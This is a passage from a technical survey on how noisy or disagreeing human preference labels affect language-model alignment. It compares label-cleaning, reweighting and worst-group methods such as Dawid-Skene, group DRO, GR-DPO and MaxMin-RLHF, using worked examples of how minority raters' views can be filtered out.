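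In a simulated test with two opposed groups and a third group that had less influence than those two combined, models trained on three-way choices predicted the opposed groups' preferences 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on two-way choices. Accuracy rose to 76% and 77% when the researchers gave the method group labels, so three-way choices achieved only part of the improvement that labels would have provided.

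### A reliability score that assumes one true answer

Rater identities are not enough to tell disagreement from error if the developer uses them only to score each rater's accuracy. The classic method for this scoring is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed pattern of errors. A table called a confusion matrix records this pattern as the probability that the rater gives each answer for each possible true label. The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another given the true label.

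*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the method as estimating the true labels and the raters' reliability together. The calculation alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out:

1. For each item, take the overall frequency of each possible true label, multiply it by the probability of every rater's answer given that label, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
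2. For each rater, re-estimate the confusion matrix by comparing the rater's answers with those probabilities.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. No one supplies the true labels, so a rater's estimated reliability depends on agreement with other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels".

Dawid-Skene works well when each item has one right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated raters classifying products. With three to seven votes per item and some adversarial raters, it recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. Without adversarial raters, its advantage was about three points. The simulation generated each vote from a true label, so it could not show what happens to a rater who rejects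 the majority's answer for good reasons.

Suppose one rater always agrees with the majority on factual questions but disagrees on every question of values, which make up 30% of items. Another has no unusual views but clicks the wrong answer on a random 30% of all items. If the model takes the majority's answers as true, both raters have a reliability of 0.7. A confusion matrix does not separate them either, because A and B in preference data are just the positions of the two answers, so the values dissenter picks A when the majority picks B about as often as the reverse.

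In the two-answer case, a rater with reliability r adds

ln(r / (1 − r))

to the log-odds of the answer they choose. This is 0.85 for a reliability of 0.7 and 2.94 for a reliability of 0.95. Now suppose three of the values dissenters and one majority rater with a reliability of 0.95 judge a question of values. The dissenters' votes add up to 2.54, less than the majority rater's 2.94. The model gives the majority rater's answer a 60% chance of being true, although three out of four raters rejected it. An equal-weight fit would have given that answer 25%. The dissenters would have won this item under a simple vote, so their loss here comes entirely from the weights.

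The next round of estimation counts the three dissenting votes as probable mistakes, which helps keep those raters' estimated reliability low. GLAD, a related model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, adds a difficulty for each item, so dissent on hard items lowers a rater's estimated ability less. But difficulty multiplies every vote on an item by the same number, so if the raters' relative abilities stay as they are here, the one rater's vote still outweighs the three dissenting votes combined.

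The dissenters' labels contain evidence that they share a view. If three raters with a reliability of 0.7 made independent mistakes, all three would be wrong on the same item 2.7% of the time, but these three dissent together on 30% of items. A model that accounted for this correlation could tell them apart from careless raters, but Dawid-Skene ignores it by assuming that raters make mistakes independently. MACE, a later model that developers also use to screen raters, assumes that anyone who is not spamming gives the correct answer. According to *Balancing Quality and Variation*, such filters often remove dissenters instead of spammers.

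### When a visible context reverses the preference

Raters can agree with each other even when a rare context changes what they prefer. Suppose they all prefer brief answers, except on questions about medication, where they all prefer detailed ones. Medication questions make up 10% of the prompts, and every label is correct.

Pooling the labels does no lasting harm on the rare medication prompts. The topic is visible in the prompt, so a model trained with equal weights can learn both rules and bring the loss close to zero on both kinds of prompt. A model that ignored the topic would fit a 90/10 split, with a loss of 0.11 on ordinary prompts and 2.30 on medication prompts.

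Learning the exception takes longer, as in the earlier example of formal and casual replies. The table below uses the same kind of model, with a shared brevity score and a correction for medication. Both start at zero and move at each step by the average pull of the labels.

| Training step | Loss on ordinary prompts | Loss on medication prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
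| 40 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

If a developer drops the 10% of pairs with the highest loss at step 10, this removes all the medication pairs and no ordinary ones. Dropping all pairs with a negative reward gap does the same. The correction then stops growing while the shared score for brevity keeps rising, so the model predicts with increasing confidence that people asking about medication want brief answers. Without the filter, it would have started scoring detailed answers to these questions higher by step 40.

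Waiting until step 100 protects the medication pairs from a filter that removes pairs with negative gaps, because by then the model ranks them as their labels do. A filter that removes a fixed share of the data would still remove them, because they have the highest loss. The model would retain the exception at first, but in this example the rising score for brevity would outweigh it within about 80 more steps. Reducing the weight of the medication pairs does less damage than removing them. No other labels on their prompts contradict theirs, so the model will eventually learn the exception at any fixed weight above zero, although training may end first.

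Real data also contains mistakes, which makes filtering more defensible. In this model, a mistaken label on an ordinary prompt always has a higher loss than a correct label on a medication prompt. A filter that removes no more pairs than there are such mistakes therefore removes none of the medication pairs. The harm begins when the developer overestimates the error rate, because the filter then removes medication pairs as well as mistakes.

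### Why rare examples matter

Removing even a few unusual pairs to get cleaner data can do considerable harm to a model's accuracy, for reasons Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases that together make up a substantial share of the data. Accuracy on these cases is limited more by the shortage of examples than by errors in the labels, so a model may have to memorize them. Feldman defines a label as memorized if the model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so otherwise.

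The argument starts from how often a case seen once in training is likely to come up again. Feldman's theorem puts a lower bound on the cost of getting such a case wrong. Provided that no single case is too common, the increase in the error rate is at least

w / (7n)

where n is the number of training examples and w is the share of the population made up of cases with a frequency between 1/(2n) and 1/n. For example, take 10,000 examples, including 2,000 cases that appear once, and let w be 0.2. Each mistake adds at least 0.0003 percentage points to the error rate, which seems negligible. Getting all 2,000 wrong adds at least 0.6 points, and the true cost may be higher because this is only a lower bound.

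Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in trained image classifiers. The networks had memorized outliers and mislabeled images, but also unusual images that markedly improved accuracy on similar test images. They expect under-represented groups to depend more on this kind of memorization. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized examples can also help with new combinations of rare features. If so, removing one kind of prompt could affect others.

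Data cleaning is difficult because, during training, a mislabeled example can look statistically identical to a useful example from a rare group. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, draws this point from Feldman's work. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorizing everything instead can hurt performance when many labels are wrong, and that the theory may not extend to typical datasets.

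### Correcting labels on frequent and rare examples

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) extends Feldman's framework to mistaken labels. In its setup, each example has one true label and appears l times, each time with an independently generated label that may be wrong. The main results on correction cover two possible labels and assume that the two error rates sum to less than 1 and that the model memorizes whatever it trains on. If two of an example's three labels are positive, for instance, the model will predict positive two-thirds of the time.

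Liu analyzes loss correction, which uses known error rates to undo the effect of noise. When both labels are equally likely to flip, this is the same formula as robust DPO. It pushes the model further towards whichever label is in the majority among an example's l copies, which helps if most of them are correct and backfires if most are wrong. Liu proves that correction beats memorizing the noisy labels with a probability of at least

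1 − e^(−2l(½ − e)²)

where the e in the exponent is the example's error rate, in cases where at least one of its labels is wrong. With an error rate of 20%, the guarantee is 83% for ten copies and over 99.9% for 50.

The guarantee is weak when an example has few copies. At the same error rate, most labels are wrong for 10% of examples with three copies, compared with about 1% of those with 11. If two of three labels are wrong, memorizing them gives the wrong answer 67% of the time, and correction raises this to 78%. If an example's only label is wrong, correction has no other labels to use. Liu also proves a lower bound on the chance that correction backfires, but the bound is too high when there are very few copies, partly because the proof counts ties as failures. For three copies it gives 21%, about twice the true figure. Rare examples are still harder to correct, since that conclusion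 follows from counting the labels directly.

Other remedies have a similar weakness. Peer loss, which scores each label against a randomly mismatched one and does not need the error rates, pushes the model to complete confidence in one answer. Liu proves that this answer is usually right for frequent examples but can easily be wrong for rare ones. Label smoothing, the idea behind conservative DPO, does worse than loss correction when most of an example's labels are right and better when most are wrong. Mistakes on frequent examples hurt overall performance more, but Liu warns that rare examples may come from historically disadvantaged groups.

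Preference data seldom contains the same comparison many times, so l has to count similar comparisons instead. Liu allows this reading, though how similar two prompts are depends on what the model has learned to recognize. A model trained for one pass may also memorize much less than the theorems require. With those reservations, the results apply to rare contexts in which raters agree about the better answer. A developer correcting labels in those contexts has too little evidence to know which ones are wrong.

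A 20% minority produces the same labels as a 20% error rate, so by the same theorems, a large number of labels makes the correction more reliable at removing the minority's view. This removal is a success in Liu's setting, where one label is true, but a harm when annotators disagree because their values differ. This kind of correction most easily erases minority views on common prompts.

### When a small loss marks a correct label

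Many cleaning methods keep the examples with the smallest losses. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove that this works for classification under two conditions. First, the chance of a wrong label must depend only on the example's true class. Second, examples of each class must be more likely to get that class's label than any other label, and more likely to get it than examples of any other class are. With two classes and equal error rates, the second condition holds if the error rate is below 50%.

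Under these conditions, in a network that fits the noisy data as well as possible, a correctly labeled example has a smaller loss than a wrongly labeled one with the same recorded label. The result still holds for a less well-trained network if its predicted probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones. With two classes and a 20% error rate, each must be within 0.3 of the ideal. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this usually holds for only some of the examples.

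The medication example shows how the condition can fail. All of its labels are correct, so the ideal probability for each is 1 and the permitted distance is 0.5. At step 10, the model gives the correct label on a medication prompt a probability of 0.26, which is 0.74 from the ideal and so exceeds the permitted distance.

If a 20% minority disagrees with the majority on every prompt, the condition can hold without protecting the minority. Under the theorem, the majority's preference would count as the true class and the minority's labels as errors, and a small loss would perfectly separate the majority's labels from the minority's. If the minority disagrees only on some kinds of prompt, the supposed errors depend on the content, and the theorem no longer applies.

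Gui and colleagues also advise averaging each example's loss over training and comparing it only with examples that have the same recorded label, because losses in different classes may not be comparable. In preference data, the label records whether the first or second answer was preferred, and that order means little. The closest equivalent would be to compare pairs within the same language, topic or other context. A developer who removed the tenth of pairs with the highest average loss in each topic would remove a tenth of the medication pairs instead of all of them. This method requires knowing the relevant contexts in advance, and it would not help a minority whose members rate the same prompts as everyone else.

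## Objectives that protect the worst-off group

Cleaning rules treat a high loss as a sign that a label is wrong. Worst-group training treats a high average loss across a group's labels as a sign that the model serves that group badly, and gives those labels more weight. This can make up for a group being outvoted as well as downweighted. However, the developer has to know which group each label belongs to and assume that more training would lower the group's loss.

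### From classifiers to preference data

Hashimoto and colleagues' *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) considered services that keep retraining on data from their own users. If speech recognition works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, so the next round of data has fewer of their recordings and the service gets even worse for them. The paper proposed training for the worst case over all sufficiently large groups, without recording who belongs to which. It cites work on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

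Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires the developer to name the groups in advance. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures placed on land or water backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water, so a classifier that relies on the background can do well on average but still fail on water birds over land. Group DRO minimizes the loss on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier currently handles worst. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) summarizes the result as much better accuracy for the worst group and slightly lower average accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found gains for minority groups, but the models became less confident about majority groups and sometimes less accurate on them. Training often took several hundred passes through the data.

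### The GR-DPO update

Ramesh and colleagues adapted group DRO to preference pairs. Their method, GR-DPO, looks for the language model π that minimizes

max over groups g of L_g(π)

where L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's labels. This is equivalent to giving each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimizing the weighted loss for the least favorable choice of weights. Training alternates between the two. Ramesh and colleagues repeat these steps:

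1. Draw a preference pair at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that loss by N/N_g, the total number of labels divided by the number from the rater's group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e raised to the power of η times the result, where η is a step size. Then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the language model on the pair, multiplying the usual DPO update by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

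The factor N/N_g makes up for differences in group size. A group with 20% of the labels appears a quarter as often as one with 80%, but each of its pairs gets four times the weight.

A simplified update uses both groups' average losses at once. Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 1.2. With η at 0.5, their weights become 0.5 × e^0.15 = 0.58 and 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.91, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.90 after five updates. Normally its loss falls as the model learns from its labels, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

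For a simple class of models, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The number of steps in their guarantee is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the labels, so it is 20 times as large when that share is 1% as when it is 20%.

Ramesh and colleagues ran simulations with two groups to compare their method, GR-DPO, with simply weighting each label by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the data, the simple weighting did almost as well as GR-DPO. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the weighting had no effect, while GR-DPO lowered the worst group's loss. They conclude that GR-DPO offers little advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

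### An experiment with five countries

Ramesh and colleagues also used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They used 572 questions answered in Nigeria, 570 in Egypt, 376 in India, 309 in China and 712 in Japan to train and evaluate Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. They held back a tenth of the data for validation and another tenth for testing.

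The experiment used a variant called GR-IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss. The squared loss pulls the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, which keeps the model from becoming completely certain. The experiment compared GR-IPO with IPO, which uses the same loss but does not weight the groups. The paper's graphs show that, averaged over five runs, GR-IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-performing country, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries.

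Groups 2 and 5 gained weight during training because the model did badly on them from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so the worst-off group is not always the smallest.

This experiment could protect a country's majority view from being outweighed by other countries, but it could not protect minority views within a country. If 55% of Nigerians chose one option and 45% chose another, every pair built from that question lists the first option as preferred, however much weight Nigeria gets.

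### When everyone gets the same answer

GR-DPO puts the group's name in the prompt. In the survey experiment, the model had to give the opinion of people in a country named in the prompt, so it could answer differently for Nigeria and Japan. In the running example of 80 raters for A and 20 for B, a model given the group's name can learn to prefer A for the majority and B for the minority, which brings both groups' losses close to zero.

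Ramesh and colleagues prove that, once the groups' scores are known, the ideal model for the worst-off group is the same as the ideal model for ordinary training, so a flexible enough model would reach the same result with equal weights. The group weights matter when the model is too limited to fit every group or when training ends early. The IPO model in the survey experiment was also given the country names, so GR-IPO's advantage there came from the weights.

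Letting the answer depend on the group can by itself help the worst-off group a lot. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures distortion, which compares the best result a group could have had with the one it got, so that 1 is ideal and higher is worse. The study used real ratings and simulated comparisons. In a test on coffee ratings, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.227 with pooled training and 1.093 with group-specific answers. In a test on ratings of completions, the figures were 1.318 and 1.059.

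Many services do not know which group a user belongs to, and developers may want a single answer for everyone on some questions, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. If GR-DPO has to give both groups in the running example one shared score for each answer, it ends at a 50/50 compromise, because favoring either answer would raise the loss of the group that prefers the other. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, so the average loss per rater rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

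Ramesh and colleagues suggest a softer version, which minimizes (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss. The table shows the result for the example when every rater counts equally in the average.

| Objective | B's probability | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss only, χ = 0 | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| χ = 0.1 | 28% | 0.33 | 1.27 | 0.52 |
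| χ = 0.25 | 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Worst group only, χ = 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In this example, any χ of 0.375 or more already gives the 50/50 result.

Whether the compromise is fair depends partly on how much one thinks the size of each group should matter. The minority's retained weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of its members has four times the influence of a majority rater. By the same rule, a single rater who disagreed with 99 others and counted as a separate group would have as much weight as the other 99 combined. The developer who defines the groups therefore decides who gets this protection, and under a worst-group objective, people with unusual views have a reason to ask for a group of their own.

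A group that supplies 20% of the labels could be half of the people affected. Even when the proportions are right, the minority may have more at stake, which the loss does not measure. For example, answer A might insult the minority's religion while answer B is just a little dull.

The effect on users is easier to calculate. Suppose β is 1, the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, and users divide in the same way as raters. After pooled training, majority users get the answer they prefer 80% of the time and minority users 20%, for an average of 68%. Under the compromise, everyone gets their preferred answer 50% of the time. A constraint on accuracy gives the same result. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires a reward model to rank answers with equal accuracy for each demographic group. In the running example, ranking A first matches every majority label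 and no minority label, so only a tie treats the groups equally.

### A separate reward model for each group

A 50/50 split between two groups' preferred answers can be a poor compromise if a third answer would suit both groups. Suppose one group scores a strict answer at 2 and a lenient one at −2, the other group does the reverse, and both score a moderate answer at 1. A model that alternates between strict and lenient gives each group an average score of 0, while the moderate answer gives both groups 1. Finding such an answer requires each group's scores for answers that may not be in the preference data.

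Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a method that learns these scores. They begin by proving that a single pooled reward model must fail some groups. They define the alignment gap as the score a group would get from a model trained only for that group, minus the score it gets from the pooled model, after the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a group u, the gap is at least

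c × ε × (1 − u's share of the raters) / β²

Here c combines several constants that describe the model and its features. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, and with more groups it measures how far u is from the rest.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because the bound is above zero for any group with sufficiently distinctive preferences. Reducing the group's share from 20% to 1% raises the size factor in the bound only from 0.8 to 0.99, while halving β quadruples the bound. The theorem assumes equal weights, so it covers the harm of being outvoted but not any further loss from a quality filter. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports the same problem in a small controlled study and also attributes it to averaging preferences into one objective.

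MaxMin-RLHF does not require the developer to know the groups, but it does need to know which labels came from the same rater:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the model that gives that person's labels the highest probability.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the raters assigned to it. Repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. While training the language model, find the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and update the language model to raise that score.

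The last step requires scores that are comparable between groups. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change any predicted choice, but that group would almost never count as the worst-off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) acknowledges this problem and rules it out by assuming a restricted form for the scores.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. They simulated an 80% majority that preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority that preferred short ones. A model trained on the pooled labels wrote very positive reviews but ignored length. With MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were both positive and short. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, so the test favored the method.

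A larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the part of human raters who followed different instructions about what to prefer. As one group came to outnumber the other, a pooled reward model got worse at predicting the smaller group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
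| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority occurs as the ratio of majority to minority raters rises from 1:1 to 2:1, when the minority is still a third of the raters. For the same two groups, the MaxMin-RLHF model beat the original Tulu2-7B in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. The model trained on pooled data at 10:1 won 55.1% and 45.1%. The better comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1, which won 56.0% and 52.0%, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the raters behind the MaxMin-RLHF model as evenly divided. Against that model, the gain for the group that was the minority at 10:1 was 8 percentage points. It was 2 and 3 points on the other two pairs of groups, in an evaluation with only 50 prompts.

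### What happens when the minority is very small

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results come close to the majority's. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. The error in a group's estimated scores shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 labels will have an error about ten times as large as it would with all 10,000. Raising the lowest score then achieves little, because the score is a poor estimate of what the group wants.

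Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have some preferences in common. All the reward models share a layer that learns general features of good answers from everyone's labels. Each group needs only a small set of weights for combining those features. If a group cares about correctness and brevity, for instance, its reward model can learn what a correct answer looks like from the majority's labels, and use the group's own labels to learn how much correctness matters to it compared with brevity.

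The remedy was tested on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the math test, both groups' scores gave 20% of their weight to correctness. The other 80% went to brevity for the majority and to teaching through guiding questions for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained on the true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, SharedRep-RLHF |
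|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Mukherjee and colleagues improved results for very small minorities, but on math their method did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%. A shared layer may hurt results for a group that has enough labels for a model to learn its preferences separately. MaxMin-RLHF's math scores also fluctuate as the minority grows, so the exact point at which one method overtakes the other may be partly due to chance.

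The groups in both tests shared a preference by design. Sharing features should therefore help most with rare contexts and with minorities that agree with the majority about much of what makes an answer good. It should help less when a group disagrees about something that the majority's labels contain no information about.

### Deciding who belongs together

These methods protect only the groups they list, so a person whose group is missing gets no protection. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO with different ways of dividing the same data. Some divisions improved fairness, while others lowered the worst group's accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) argues that a worst-group objective makes sense only if the model serves some groups better than others.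 Its 24 groups describe how a question is phrased, including its language and how much financial or medical knowledge it shows. Before using these groups, the researchers checked that answer quality differed between them for the same question.

Dividing people into more groups can reveal a hidden minority, but it also takes more data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard theory, in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to m × log m, where m is the number of groups. Going from two groups to 20 multiplies the number of examples by about 43.

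If nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can try to infer them. MaxMin-RLHF infers them from each rater's choices. In the Tulu2-7B test, it sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but each of those raters followed one of two fixed instructions, which human raters seldom do. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) splits the data into the two groups whose average rewards from the model differ most, then trains the model to do well on the harder group. This can help with neglected kinds of prompt, but it separates easy cases from hard ones, so a minority of raters who answer the same prompts as everyone else would not form their own group.

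Wrong guesses about which group users belong to reduce the benefit gradually. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trained a model to predict film preferences using clusters of similar users. The model was right 75.7% of the time with the original clusters, compared with 71.9% for a method that ignored them. The advantage shrank as the researchers replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones, and disappeared when all the labels were random.

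### When a high loss is noise

Even when the groups are known, a group's loss can be high because its labels are unreliable. Suppose one group's labels are coin flips, and another group agrees about everything but has 5% of its labels reversed by accident. No model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on the first group or 0.20 on the second.

GR-DPO still moves weight to the coin-flip group. If both groups have reached their lowest achievable loss and start with equal weight, ten updates with a step size of 0.5 give the coin-flip group 92% of the weight, and 20 updates give it 99%. Training then depends almost entirely on labels from which the model can learn nothing. DPO starts with a loss of 0.69 on every label, so the untrained model already achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss, and learning what the other group wants does not improve the objective.

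*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022), by Agarwal and Zhang, proves that choosing the model with the lowest worst-group loss can leave a group much worse off than necessary, even with just two groups and two candidate models. In its example, one group's data has no noise and the other's has a lot. The model with the lowest worst-group loss gives one group a loss 0.21 higher than the best it could have had, while the other model keeps both groups within 0.03 of their best.

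Most of the experimental evidence comes from image datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) randomly flipped labels in the Waterbirds dataset and found that a method that explicitly corrects for label noise was more stable than methods based on the loss.

Methods that infer the groups from the model's mistakes can fail badly. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them. RAD trains a deliberately simple model and gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong. SELF retrains only on the mistakes with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds.

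| Method | No noise | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups, weighted by size | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD after correcting labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

Label noise explains the collapse. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the examples and a biased model gets all of them wrong. If 10% of labels are then reversed at random, out of every 100 examples the model will appear to get wrong 4.5 correctly labeled minority examples and 9.5 mislabeled majority ones. A rule that uses apparent errors to find the minority will therefore mostly select mislabeled examples. Weights based only on group size hold up much better because they do not depend on the loss.

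The correction in the last row of the table replaces each label with the majority vote among the most similar examples. Stromberg and colleagues found that this removed most of the noise. It works because similar images nearly always belong to the same class, but similar examples in preference data may not share a label. If minority annotators rate the same prompts as everyone else, the examples most similar to theirs will mostly have majority labels, and the correction would overwrite their choices before the worst-group method could protect them. The correction is safer for rare contexts in which raters agree, but it can fail there too if the mistakes are concentrated in the rare group, as the Optimal Transport study found.

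*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of giving weight to high-loss examples. Its method still beat the alternatives after the researchers reversed 10% or 20% of the labels in a set of ordinary photographs. They suggest that losses on mislabeled examples fluctuate during training while losses on minority examples stay high, so repeatedly selecting high-loss examples will mostly pick out the minority. Raters who share a value do dissent consistently, which fits this explanation. But the experiment measured how accurately models classify familiar images and how well they recognize unfamiliar kinds, not whether the extra weight reached a minority.

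### Subtracting the floor

Agarwal and Zhang's solution is to compare groups by excess loss, which is a group's current loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. In the coin-flip example, an untrained model has an excess loss of 0 on the coin-flip group and 0.49 on the other, so the weight now goes to the group the model can learn from. If two groups hold opposite views and never make mistakes, the lowest achievable loss is zero for both, and the result is still the 50/50 compromise.

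Excess loss also corrects for differences in how much information is available about each group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of patients at two hospitals, one of which runs additional medical tests. The extra information makes that hospital's patients easier to predict, so the lowest achievable loss differs between the hospitals even if their patients are alike.

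*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) identifies the method's main challenge as the fact that the floors are unknown. A developer can estimate each group's floor by training a separate model for that group, but a model trained on a small group's few labels may memorize them. The estimated floor will then be too low, and the group will appear to have more room for improvement than it does.

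A floor can also hide disagreement within a group. If half of a group's members always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the group has the same floor of 0.69 as a group whose members choose at random. The divided group's excess loss is zero when the model gives A and B equal probability, although every member has a firm view.

Results so far are mixed but mostly favorable. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) compared a version of the idea with group DRO on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. That version did slightly worse than group DRO on the original labels but better when the researchers added different amounts of noise to different groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026) limits how far excess loss can raise a group's weight. In a clinical text task with a 70-billion-parameter language model, its average loss per group was 34.4% lower than standard group DRO's. Neither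 experiment involved people with conflicting preferences.

### Removing outliers first

Another response is to remove the labels that look most like errors and protect the worst-off among the rest. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that worst-case training (DRO) performed poorly and unstably on large datasets, and traced much of this to outliers. Its method, which does not use group labels, sets aside a chosen share of the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the others. In the paper's experiments, this made DRO more accurate and stable.

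In the running example, the method brings back the problem that worst-group training was meant to solve. Suppose DRO minimizes the average loss over the worst-fitting half of the labels. Without trimming, that half contains all 20 minority labels and 30 majority labels, so B's probability settles at 40%. If the developer first trims the worst-fitting 10% of the labels, all of which are minority labels, the worst half of the remaining 90 contains ten minority labels and 35 majority labels, and B's probability falls to 22%. Trimming 20% removes all the minority labels.

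| Share set aside | Minority labels left | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 22% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |

Trimming by loss cannot separate errors from dissent here, because an accidental vote for B has the same loss as a sincere one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also notes that Zhai and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm converges, and that its filter can fail even to estimate an average from contaminated data.

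A more promising approach adds information from outside the noisy labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of examples with carefully checked labels and known groups. It gives more weight to the other training examples that would most help the worst-off group in the checked set. When the researchers reversed up to 40% of the other labels, accuracy on the worst-off group fell only slightly. They recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small set.

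For preference data, the checked set would have to include minority annotators' labels and keep the ones those annotators confirm. If the developer checks labels by majority vote, the reweighting will favor training examples that agree with the majority.

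## Experiments that clean or reweight noisy preferences

Researchers who clean preference data usually judge the result by whether the trained model's answers improve on average. By that standard, the best cleaning methods work well, and leaving errors in the data can make answers noticeably worse. But the average can rise even if cleaning removes a minority's views along with the errors.

### What noise costs

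Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much noise hurts performance by adding it themselves. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, and the reward model labeled them. The researchers then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the language model on the result with DPO. They measured success by the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer outscored the untrained model's.

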